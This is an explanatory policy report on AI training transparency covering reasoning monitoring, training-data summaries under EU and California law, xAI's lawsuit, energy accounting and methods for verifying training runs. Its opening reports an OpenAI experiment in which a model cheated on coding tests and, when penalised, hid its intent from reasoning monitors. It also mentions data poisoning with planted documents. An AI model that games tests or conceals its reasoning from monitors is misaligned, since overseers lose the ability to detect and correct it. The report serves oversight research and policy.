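Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, and developers check these steps for signs of misbehaviour, often with the help of another model. How well this works depends on how the developer trained the model. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes an experiment at OpenAI that used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks. The model often cheated, for example by altering code to pass the tests without solving the problem, and its written reasoning frequently described the plan. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model continued to cheat but wrote much less about it.

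To judge how far to trust a model's written reasoning, outsiders need to know whether training rewarded or penalised it. Some developers have disclosed this voluntarily. When OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, it stated that it had not directly supervised their written reasoning. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that scored Claude Mythos Preview's work access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. This disclosure gives readers reason to be more cautious when monitoring of that model's reasoning finds no problems.

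### Which of these facts the law would bring out

The table shows how far each of the public disclosures, and the EU's confidential technical file, would reveal the facts in these experiments.

| Fact | EU training-data summary | AB 2013 summary | EU technical file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer removed hazardous material | Not required | Probably, in general terms | Yes, in the account of data selection |
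| Where planted documents could have entered | Large datasets and largest domains | Sources or owners of datasets | Sources in more detail |
| Whether test questions were in the data | Only the latest collection date | Only the collection period | Perhaps, if the developer describes its checks |
| Whether training rewarded written reasoning | Not required | Not required | Perhaps, in the account of training methods |

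The EU summary's section on removal covers only illegal content, so developers have no clear place to report filtering out legal material such as a textbook on dangerous viruses. OpenAI volunteers that it filtered its text for "quality and safety", but doesn't specify whether this affected biology. California's law goes further by requiring developers to explain why they cleaned their data, though an answer such as "to improve safety" might be enough for a high-level summary.

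No summary could reveal a set of 250 planted documents, because an attacker can put them on an obscure site that would never be among the top 10% of domains by amount of content. A complete summary would still help investigators once someone discovers a trigger phrase, because they could search for it in the named version of a public dataset. They cannot do this reliably if the provider writes only "Common Crawl" without the version.

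The latest collection date is the useful field for judging whether training data overlaps with tests. OpenAI collected some of GPT-6 Astra's data as late as 6 August 2026, less than a month before release. If that date is right, the data described in the summary cannot include questions first published later, but it may include older public tests. Anthropic mentions unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, which could also contain tests because researchers publish many of them on those two sites.

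The summaries would reveal nothing about rewards for written reasoning, because these are a training method, not a data source. An official could request this information as part of the EU's technical file, where the Code of Practice recommends about 400 words on the training process. But a developer could write that description without mentioning the rewards.

The Commission could add some of these facts to its template with little harm to developers. It could have providers state whether they filtered out material on biological weapons, whether they searched for test questions, and whether any reward depended on the model's written reasoning. A rival would learn little from these answers. A full list of domains, or each source's share of the mix, would be more useful both to rivals and to people looking for planted or copyrighted text.

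### xAI's suit against California

xAI, the developer of Grok, made the trade-secret objection to AB 2013 in court. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its complaint describes the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that datasets are valuable because they are not public (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In its request for an injunction, it said the disclosures would hand competitors a "roadmap" to its models, as Law360 reported in *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

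xAI makes three constitutional claims against the law. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech about Grok's development, so it asks for strict scrutiny, which would require the state to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. It also argues that forced disclosure of trade secrets takes its property without compensation, and that the law is too vague. In a later brief, xAI said that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect for their own models.

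California replies that the summaries are factual disclosures about a product, like other information sellers must provide, and so should face an easier test. Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the bill, said consumers could use them to compare competing systems. The state also argues that the summaries could help people work out where a system's biases might come from. On trade secrets, it points out that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

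On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's suit against it continues. He let the suit proceed because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against xAI, but he found xAI's property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. On the First Amendment claim, he treated the required summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

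xAI appealed, and several groups filed briefs on California's side in July. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against governments, argues that legislators should have wide freedom to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, one of its lawyers adds that companies should not be the ones to decide what the public learns about their systems. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed another brief, together with 28 scholars and civil society groups (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *xAI LLC v. Bonta*, 2026).

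The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works that it got from other people. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), it also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply. A company's selection of other people's material can be a trade secret even if none of the items is, which weakens the first point. The second is stronger, because xAI has itself published a California disclosure that names categories of data so broad that a rival could probably learn little from them.

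But disclosures this vague also weaken California's case, because consumers can learn little from them. If the state demanded enough detail for people to compare systems, xAI's objection would become more serious. Giving the details to a regulator in confidence would avoid some of this conflict. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest of the Ninth Circuit asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

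The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and developers must continue to comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to protect xAI from enforcement while the case continues, so the ruling will not settle the constitutional questions.

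## How training energy is measured and what it shows

Developers can report how much electricity a training run used. This figure is directly relevant to carbon emissions, water use and local power grids, and gives a rough idea of how large the run was. But officials can learn almost nothing from it about whether someone could misuse the model or whether its developer can control it.

### From chips to kilowatt-hours

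The usual calculation starts from the same chip-hours that developers use to estimate compute:

energy = chips × hours × average power per chip × data-centre overhead

GPU-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, and Meta reported 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B. The average power each chip drew is harder to establish. NVIDIA gives the H100 chips that Meta used a rated power of 700 watts, which is roughly the most a chip should draw in sustained work. At that power, the chips would have used about 21,600 megawatt-hours (MWh) during the run.

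A meter records the power that chips actually draw, which falls when they wait for data or restart after a failure. Power doesn't fall in proportion to utilization, because a chip also uses electricity to move data and keep its circuits running. A chip computing at 40% of its maximum speed may still draw most of its rated power, so multiplying rated power by utilization would greatly underestimate the power drawn.

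The result also depends on which equipment the developer includes. AI chips sit in servers with ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. NVIDIA's server with eight H100s can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Using that maximum would raise the Llama figure to 39,300 MWh. Servers rarely run at their maximum, so the true figure is probably between these two estimates.

Data-centre overhead covers cooling and losses in power equipment. Operators express it as the building's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. A value of 1.1 adds 10%, which would bring the upper figure to about 43,300 MWh, twice the estimate for the chips alone. Two developers could therefore report very different figures for the same run without either making an arithmetic error.

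An energy figure for the final training run also leaves out the work that led to it. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* examines Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, and counts early experiments, failed runs and debugging as well as the final training. Few outsiders could do the same for another company's model, because they would need that company's internal records of chip use.

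### From electricity to emissions

A developer estimates a training run's emissions by multiplying its electricity use by the emissions per kilowatt-hour, which it can calculate in either of two ways. The location-based method uses the average for the local grid. The market-based method uses the rate for the electricity the company has contracted for, including certificates for renewable power generated elsewhere.

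Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B lists training emissions of 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method. The market-based figure is zero because Meta matches its electricity use with renewable energy. To compare the physical effects of two runs, a reader needs the location-based figures, or each run's energy use and location.

### Checking AI21's figures against each other

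The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed enough about its Jurassic-2 model for an outsider to check whether the compute and electricity figures are consistent. It disclosed them for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on what they make public. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) lists 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute and 570,000 to 760,000 kWh of electricity.

One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so the calculation is:

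6.00 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ (570,000 × 3.6 × 10^6 joules) ≈ 2.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule

The higher energy figure gives 2.2 × 10^11. AI21 used 768 NVIDIA A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPU v4 chips. The table compares the result with what these chips could do at peak speed, using NVIDIA's rated power for the A100 and the highest power Google measured for the TPU.

| Chips | Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | Power per chip | Peak FLOP per joule | AI21's result as a share of peak |
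|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 10^12 | 400 watts | 7.8 × 10^11 | 28–37% |
| TPU v4 | 275 × 10^12 | 192 watts | 1.4 × 10^12 | 15–20% |
| Both, in the numbers AI21 listed | | | 1.1 × 10^12 | 19–26% |

If chips ran at 40% utilization and the rest of the servers and the building added 50% to the chips' electricity use, the share would be about 27%. AI21's figures are therefore plausible, though a little low if the TPUs did most of the computation.

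A correct result cannot exceed 100%, so a higher figure would mean that the developer had overstated its compute or left out some of its electricity, perhaps by counting only one of two clusters. A result of 5% would suggest that the chips stood idle for long periods, or that the energy figure covered experiments missing from the compute figure. It could also point to undeclared training, so a regulator would have reason to ask about it.

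AI21's other answers are harder to reconcile. It said development took eight weeks. If all 2,816 chips had trained the model for that whole time, their utilization would have been only about 15%, and at the power levels in the table they would have used about 940,000 kWh before overhead, more than AI21 reported. Some of the chips were probably used for the model for only part of that time.

The model had 60 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion training tokens, so the standard formula gives 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the reported total. AI21 may have included calculations that its software repeated to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the estimate to 5.8 × 10^23. The Commission excludes such repeats, so the compute figure for the same run could be lower under the law than in an energy check.

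AI21 gave its emissions as "2-300" tonnes, which probably means 200 to 300. That range implies 350 to 395 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, close to the US average at the time, whereas 2 tonnes would imply about 3 grams, far cleaner than almost any large grid. Stanford CRFM's graders evidently also read it as 200 to 300, because they commented that the first digit could be 2 or 3.

None of these checks proves that AI21's figures are true. If the company calculated its energy use from chip-hours and rated power instead of metering it, an error in the chip-hours would carry over into the energy figure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI21 had stopped disclosing compute, energy and emissions, so the public can no longer run the same check on its newer models.

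### Mistral's life-cycle study

In July 2025, the French developer Mistral AI published a broader account, *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, which covers hardware manufacturing as well as electricity and uses the location-based method. Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the study.

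| Impact of Mistral Large 2 | Total to January 2025 | One 400-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases (carbon dioxide equivalent) | 20,400 tonnes | 1.14 grams |
| Water consumed | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 millilitres |
| Use of scarce materials (antimony equivalent) | 660 kilograms | 0.16 milligrams |

The totals cover more than training. Mistral introduces them as the footprint of training but also describes them as the model's impacts "after 18 months of usage". It released Large 2 only in July 2024, so the 18 months probably include development. The figures for one response exclude the user's device.

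Mistral calls the study a first approximation. Its staff had to estimate the impact of making GPUs because nobody had published a reliable inventory of the materials and energy involved, and Carbone 4 says that hardware accounts for a significant share of the total. The study covers more of the environmental impact than AI21's disclosure did, but Mistral published no figure for kilowatt-hours or FLOP, so regulators and other outsiders can't repeat the AI21 check.

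OpenAI's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra is one input to the energy formula. Assuming each GPU and its share of a server drew 1.5 kilowatts, the cluster would have needed about 150 megawatts, excluding cooling.

### The missing European method

An EU provider that doesn't know the energy figure for its technical file can estimate it from the computing resources it used, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Energy and resource efficiency*. This estimate is better than nothing for calculating emissions, but it can't serve as an independent check on compute.

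Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Code of Practice conflicts with the Act by letting providers answer "N/A" when their computing suppliers withhold information (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). His objection is strong because a company that rents chips knows how many it rented and for how long, and can look up their rated power, so it can nearly always roughly estimate the energy used.

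The Commission had told the complainant that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain that position and address the energy question (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed the inquiry on 8 October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026)), but she cannot force it to do so.

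The Commission has been looking for a common method of measuring AI's energy use for at least two years. In November 2024 Kilian Gross, a head of unit at the AI Office, said the Commission would put a method into a delegated act, a form of EU secondary law, once it had one. His colleague Irina Orssich said that during the negotiations over the Act "it was hardly possible to measure" this energy use (Euronews (2024)). In April 2026 the Commission asked developers to contribute to a study on the subject by 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026).

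The study covers both training and use of the finished model, and is meant to inform a measurement framework and a possible energy label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The Commission appears not to have adopted a measurement method yet. The AI Act also gives the Commission no legal basis for an energy label, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*.

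A method would need to specify at least whether to count chips or whole servers, whether to add the building's overhead, and whether to include failed runs, since these choices changed the results above. Even then, officials would have only an energy figure, not an environmental assessment. The Green Software Foundation points out that the Act does not require providers to measure carbon emissions and does not cover emissions from making hardware.

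In October 2026 the Commission also proposed a common rating scheme for data centres (ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026)). The ratings could help people compare data centres, but a single centre may train several models and serve many others, so its rating would not show how much electricity any one model used.

### What officials can learn from the figure

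For climate policy, a metered energy total and a location are nearly enough to estimate emissions from electricity. Water use is less certain because it depends on how the data centre cools its equipment and how local power stations generate electricity. AI21 gave no water figure and referred readers to its cloud suppliers' sustainability programmes.

A grid operator needs to know when electricity is used as well as how much. A run of 20,000 MWh spread evenly over a year draws about 2.3 megawatts, but the same run completed in 30 days draws about 28. The AI Office can calculate the average power from the energy and training time on the Code's form, but the developer fills in the form after training, which is too late to help a local grid prepare.

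Energy is a poor substitute for a compute count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, its chips draw their rated power, and everything else adds 20%. The run would take about 10,700 MWh on A100 chips but only about 5,900 on the newer H100s. An official who knows the type of chip can use the energy figure to judge whether a compute claim is reasonable. Without it, a fall in energy use from one model to the next could mean either a smaller run or better chips. (Power readings may also help reveal a run that nobody has reported.)

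The energy figure is even less useful for judging what a model can do. For example, the filtered and unfiltered models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments would have taken roughly the same amount of electricity to train, despite their very different knowledge of biological threats. The figure also would not show whether reinforcement learning had taught a model to hide its intentions or to follow instructions faithfully.

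### Whether training is the right part to measure

Some people object that training is a shrinking share of AI's energy use, since a developer trains a model once but users may run it billions of times a day. Mistral's figures support this for popular models. Its total of 20,400 tonnes equals the emissions from about 18 billion responses of 400 tokens, which a service producing a billion a day would reach in 18 days. The service would match the emissions from training alone sooner, because Mistral's total includes some use.

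Mistral recommends that developers calculate the ratio of use to total impact but would make publishing it optional, and it did not include the ratio in its own disclosure. The ratio would show directly whether the objection holds for each model. It would vary widely, because a little-used model may never consume as much electricity in use as it did in training.

The energy used for training can grow quickly even while its share of AI's total energy use falls. The compute used to train the largest models is probably still rising faster than chip efficiency. The division between training and use is also less clear than it was. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of answers much as it does for users, but the electricity counts as training.

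The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the figures for training and require figures for use as well. Legislators could have done this in the AI Act. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) describes how negotiators weakened the environmental provisions that the European Parliament had supported in June 2023, particularly those on the energy consumed when models are used. Officials can't work out a total from the sample task on the Code's form without knowing how many tasks are run and how much energy each one takes.

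## How reports about a training run can be checked

The compute, data and energy figures in a training-run report come from the developer's own records. An official checking the report has to find out whether the run took place as described, whether the developer trained on the data it listed, and whether it left any runs unreported. Good evidence on one point may not help with the others, since a developer can describe one model honestly while training a second in another building. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, borrows two terms from arms control for this distinction. "Correctness" means that declared chips do what their owner declared, and "completeness" means that the declaration leaves no chips out.

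### Comparing the figures with other records

The easiest check uses only the developer's own figures. Model size, chip-hours and electricity can each be used to estimate the size of the same run, so the estimates should roughly agree, as AI21's mostly did. Comparing them can expose a careless error or a crude lie. But a developer that invents a number of chip-hours can easily calculate other figures to match, so an official also needs records kept by someone else.

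An official could check a developer's compute figure against a cloud company's invoices, which show what type of chip the developer rented, how many and for how long, but not what the chips computed. If the developer owns its chips, purchase records show the number but not the hours. Suppose Meta had rented the chips for Llama 3.1 405B, and the invoices showed the 30.84 million H100-hours listed on the model card. Running at peak speed throughout, those chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so a claim of 2 × 10^26 would have to be false. A claim of 2 × 10^25 would be possible, but it would imply that the chips ran at 18% of peak speed on average, less than half the utilization Meta reported for the run, and an official could ask why.

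Electricity bills can help in the same way if officials know how much power servers actually draw. Parshall cites measurements from *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) in which even the heaviest jobs averaged no more than 76% of the rated power of a server with eight H100s. At that rate, the servers for the Llama run used at most about 29,900 MWh, not the 39,300 MWh that their rated maximum implies. A much larger bill would suggest that the site was also doing something else.

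People with no access to a company's records can still estimate the computing capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI finds large AI data centres through news reports and satellite images, then studies the images together with permits and company disclosures (Epoch AI's *Methodology*). Its researchers rely mainly on the cooling equipment, usually on the roof or around the edge of the building, which they identify and measure to estimate how much power the whole facility can use. This is typically about 1.3 times the power available to the computers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The researchers then estimate computing capacity from the computers' power and the likely type of chip.

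Epoch AI's researchers told TechSpot that estimates of a data center's capacity based on its cooling can vary by as much as a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch AI has published its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, so another group could struggle to repeat the work.

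Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, shows what an outsider can and cannot learn about a computing site. It estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for its computers and the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. At 40% utilization, a site of that size could perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about 35 hours and about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the capacity estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the 90-day figure could be as low as 3 × 10^26 or as high as 1.2 × 10^27.

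An official could use such an estimate to reject a claim far too large for the developer's known sites. The estimate cannot show that any particular run happened, because the same chips could have spent the 90 days answering users' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images only as a supplement to more robust methods.

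### Repeating randomly chosen parts of the run

To find out whether a developer really did the computation it reported, a checker can do some of it again. Repeating whole runs is out of the question, because a government that did so would need as much compute as all the developers combined. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a way to repeat only a sample, based on an earlier technique called proof-of-learning. It works roughly like this:

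1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, which developers do anyway. It also records the settings, the random seed and the exact order of the data.
2. The developer sends the checker a hash of each saved copy and of the data. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing anything in the file produces a completely different code, so the checker will notice if the developer substitutes another file later.
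3. The checker chooses some segments of the run at random, each segment being the training between two saved copies.
4. The developer supplies the files for those segments, and the checker confirms that they match the hashes.
5. The checker loads the copy from the start of a segment, trains it on the listed data, and compares the result with the copy that the developer saved at the end.

The checker must choose the segments after the developer has sent the hashes. Otherwise, the developer could do honest work only on the segments it expected to be checked. *SciCheck* (2026) selects them using a random number generated only after the hashes are sent, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. The developer can then delete the other segments, which saves a lot of storage because each saved copy of a large model may take up terabytes.

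The repeated segment will not match the original exactly, because small variations in the hardware make even two honest runs drift apart. The checker therefore needs a measure of how large the mismatch is. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use this one:

error = ‖R − E‖ ÷ ½(‖R − S‖ + ‖E − S‖)

S is the list of the model's parameters at the start of the segment, E is the developer's list at the end, and R is the checker's list after repeating the training. The double bars stand for the distance between two lists. The formula divides the distance between E and R by the average distance that training moved the parameters. If the resulting error is larger than hardware variation can explain, the developer did not train that segment as it reported.

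### How many segments to check

Suppose a developer splits a run into 1,000 segments, 10 of which are false, and a checker repeats segments chosen at random. The first choice misses the false segments with probability 990/1,000. If it does, the second misses them with probability 989/999, and so on. The product of these probabilities is the chance of missing all 10, and 1 minus that product is the chance of catching at least one. The table assumes that the checker always recognises a false segment when it repeats one.

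| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of catching one with 20 checks | With 50 checks | With 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 65% | 93% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If a run is divided into 1,000 equally long segments, checking 50 of them takes 5% of the original training compute. That is enough to catch a developer that falsified a tenth of its run, but it would probably miss one that falsified a single segment. A single segment can still contain a lot of training. In K2-Horizon's main pretraining stage, each would cover 450 steps and about 15 billion tokens.

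A small sample is most useful for confirming the broad facts of a run, such as its compute. To understate compute by half, a developer would have to omit half the training from its report, which would create gaps between the saved copies of the model. A small sample could much more easily miss a few billion tokens of undeclared text.

### Testing what the model has just read

Choi and colleagues add a test that needs less computation, so a checker can apply it to every segment. Shortly after training on a text, a model predicts it unusually well compared with similar text it has not seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. If a developer truthfully reports that it used certain documents in segment 12, the copy saved at the end of that segment should predict them better than the copy saved before it. If the developer fabricated the copy or trained it on something else, this pattern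 will be missing.

They tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also tested it on published copies of the Pythia models, the largest with 1 billion parameters. Checking 1% of the data in each segment was enough, and the new tests added about 1.3% to the compute used for training. The pattern was clearer in larger models, but it weakened towards the end of training, when each step changes the parameters less.

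A dishonest developer might also finish training and then look for a more respectable dataset that could have produced the same model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed from the hashes of the data. The seed fixes the initial parameters and the order in which the model sees the documents. Changing a single document would change the whole order, and the saved copies of the model would no longer match it.

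The prediction test exposes a developer that claims to have used text it left out. It cannot find text that the developer added secretly, because the checker does not know what to test for, but repeating the training segment can reveal such additions. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to a segment, and the repeated training produced a visibly different model.

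But both checks would probably miss a small addition in a few segments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, so it probably would not reveal 250 poisoned documents among trillions of tokens. They also describe the method as a set of practical tests, with no proof that it will defeat every attack.

A larger gap is that the method cannot cover reinforcement learning. The method depends on fixing the data before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own data during training.

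Developers will also object to handing over their data and unreleased models. Shavit suggests repeating the segments on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so that the checker learns only whether the segment passed. Somebody would have to build such a cluster with hardware close enough to the developer's own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "a tall order" between rival states. It should be easier between a regulator and a company the regulator can fine.

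### Recording the run as it happens

In partial re-running, the developer writes the record and the checker tests it afterwards. Alternatively, someone else can write the record during training. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues at Ghent University built a working prototype of this, described in *AIBoMGen* (2026), that produces an "AI bill of materials", a signed list of what went into a model and what came out.

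A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and its settings through a restricted interface that doesn't let it run its own code on the platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes the input and output files, and records the software it used. It then signs the record with a private key that only the platform holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the platform issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. A buyer could hash the model file it received and check whether the result matches the hash in the record.

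Vandendriessche and colleagues tested the prototype on a single computer with a consumer graphics card, training small models to sort data into categories or predict numbers. Producing the record took less than half a second on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The record also revealed changes to any of the listed files.

The experiment shows that record-keeping adds little overhead. The harder problem is that someone independent must control the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, but a frontier developer would be reluctant to train there. The prototype, which its creators do not intend for production use, accepts only approved training procedures, while frontier developers write their own software and change it constantly.

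A signed record proves only which file the platform used. The record is valid even if the file contains poisoned or biased data. An official would still have to open the dataset to compare it with the description in a training-data summary.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that makes a signed record of every training step and re-runs randomly chosen steps as training proceeds. Each record contains compact fingerprints of the model and data before and after the step. The developer can use its own training software. With a 2-billion-parameter model, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as without it.

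With access to the model and its data, a checker can use these entries to test whether a particular text was in the training data. That would help answer questions that the public summaries leave open, such as whether a developer trained on a benchmark's test questions. The fast version of the system relies on the developer being unable to copy or alter the disguised program that signs the entries, which is a strong assumption about a company with hundreds of skilled engineers and full control of its own machines.

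A developer could remove most of the need for trust with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. But Liu and Sharma report that one such system takes just under a second for each training step of a model with 10 million parameters. The largest K2 model has 37,500 times as many parameters and went through 450,000 steps of main pretraining alone. *OVIG* (2026) also says that such proofs require too much computation for the routine training of large models.

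### Receipts from the chips

The chips themselves could also keep the record. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called FlexHEG, in which each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can see all the data and instructions going in and out. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret key that the second processor uses to sign its statements.

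The second processor counts the chip's operations and attaches a signed receipt to each result the chip passes on. If three chips contribute 2 × 10^20, 3 × 10^20 and 5 × 10^20 FLOP to one intermediate version of a model, the next processor adds their receipts and issues a new one for 10^21 FLOP. Following the receipts back to the model's random starting values gives the total for the whole run. The processors have to track where each contribution came from so that they don't count the same work twice when several chips use the same result.

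The final receipt could be as limited as "less than 10^25 FLOP", which would be enough to answer the legal question without revealing the exact figure. Receipts could also include hashes of the training data. Officials would still need rules on what to count in the total, such as whether to include the training of a teacher model if the developer used one.

If a data centre's owner had receipts for all of its work, they could also show that it had not been used for anything else, which Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting. For example, if a data centre with 10,000 H100s accounted for 90% of its chip time over 90 days, the remaining 10% would allow at most 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, even at peak speed, which is too little for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The unaccounted time at two such data centres, or at one over six months, could be enough for that run, so the accounts must cover all of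 a developer's sites over a long period.

No one has built a complete FlexHEG system. Petrie and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to stop a developer from bringing in uncounted computation disguised as ordinary training data. They expect early versions to compromise on security and to need occasional physical inspections. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that a version that owners could add to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed both FlexHEG and proof of training as "requires R&D".

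### Metering a data centre from outside

A power meter on the cable into a building can help detect training without access to the chips or the software running on them. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with it. Chips that answer users' requests do not normally follow such a regular cycle.

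Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a program that looks for this rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. They simulated the power use of data centres whose operators had declared that they were only serving users. When the operator made no attempt to hide its training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The power meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Concealment can lower the detection rate, though it tends to make training more expensive.

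The 96% figure applies to five-minute observations. A day contains 288 of them, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a data centre with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over longer periods. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

All of this is simulated, because the researchers had no measurements from a real facility. They based their model of training power on published data, but they had to devise the model of ordinary use themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. The program also detects a regular rhythm, so a job other than training that repeats every second could set it off. Even a correct alarm would not show how many FLOP the run used or what data went into it.

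*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes 23.4 hours of recordings from a sensor that measured the current flowing into a GPU. A program learned the pattern of the declared work from a reference recording and flagged anything different. It found all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Its weakness is that if the reference recording is inaccurate, it may miss training without giving any sign that something is wrong.

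### Searching for runs that nobody reported

None of these methods can find a cluster that officials don't know about. Shavit notes that even publishing hashed records of all its large runs would not prove that a company had trained nothing else. A search for unreported runs has to start from the chips or from the electricity they use.

Chips are fairly easy to track at first because few factories make them. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023 that could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. He proposes a directory that lists the owner of every AI chip from the factory onwards. At random moments, each chip would save a hash of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner for the training record behind each hash. They would then repeat segments of the training to catch owners who submit false records to hide undeclared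 runs.

Shavit calculates that if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the chips would need security features that many of those already sold don't have, and somebody would have to find the older ones.

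Parshall looks at electricity use instead. He imagines a treaty that requires anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to register them. A site with 16 chips and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. That load would stand out on a home's meter and, in most cases, on a business's own meter. If the site shared a meter with a much larger business, inspectors would have to visit.

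The number of inspections needed can be calculated in the same way as the number of segments to repeat. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States use enough electricity to hide 16 chips. A covert run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 of these sites to finish in two years. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the covert sites. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

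A smaller run is much harder to find. A run at 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would need only 13 such sites, and the number of inspections rises to about 24,000 a year. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a hidden site and that officials can trust the electricity data. They also exclude sites that generate their own power off the grid.

Electricity companies already use a similar method to catch thieves. In British Columbia, BC Hydro located illegal cannabis farms by comparing the power leaving its substations with the readings on customers' meters. Many of these farms used about as much power as a 16-chip site. Parshall reports that the method cut annual theft by more than 80%. Nobody has yet used it to look for AI training, and collecting such data from customers would raise privacy objections.

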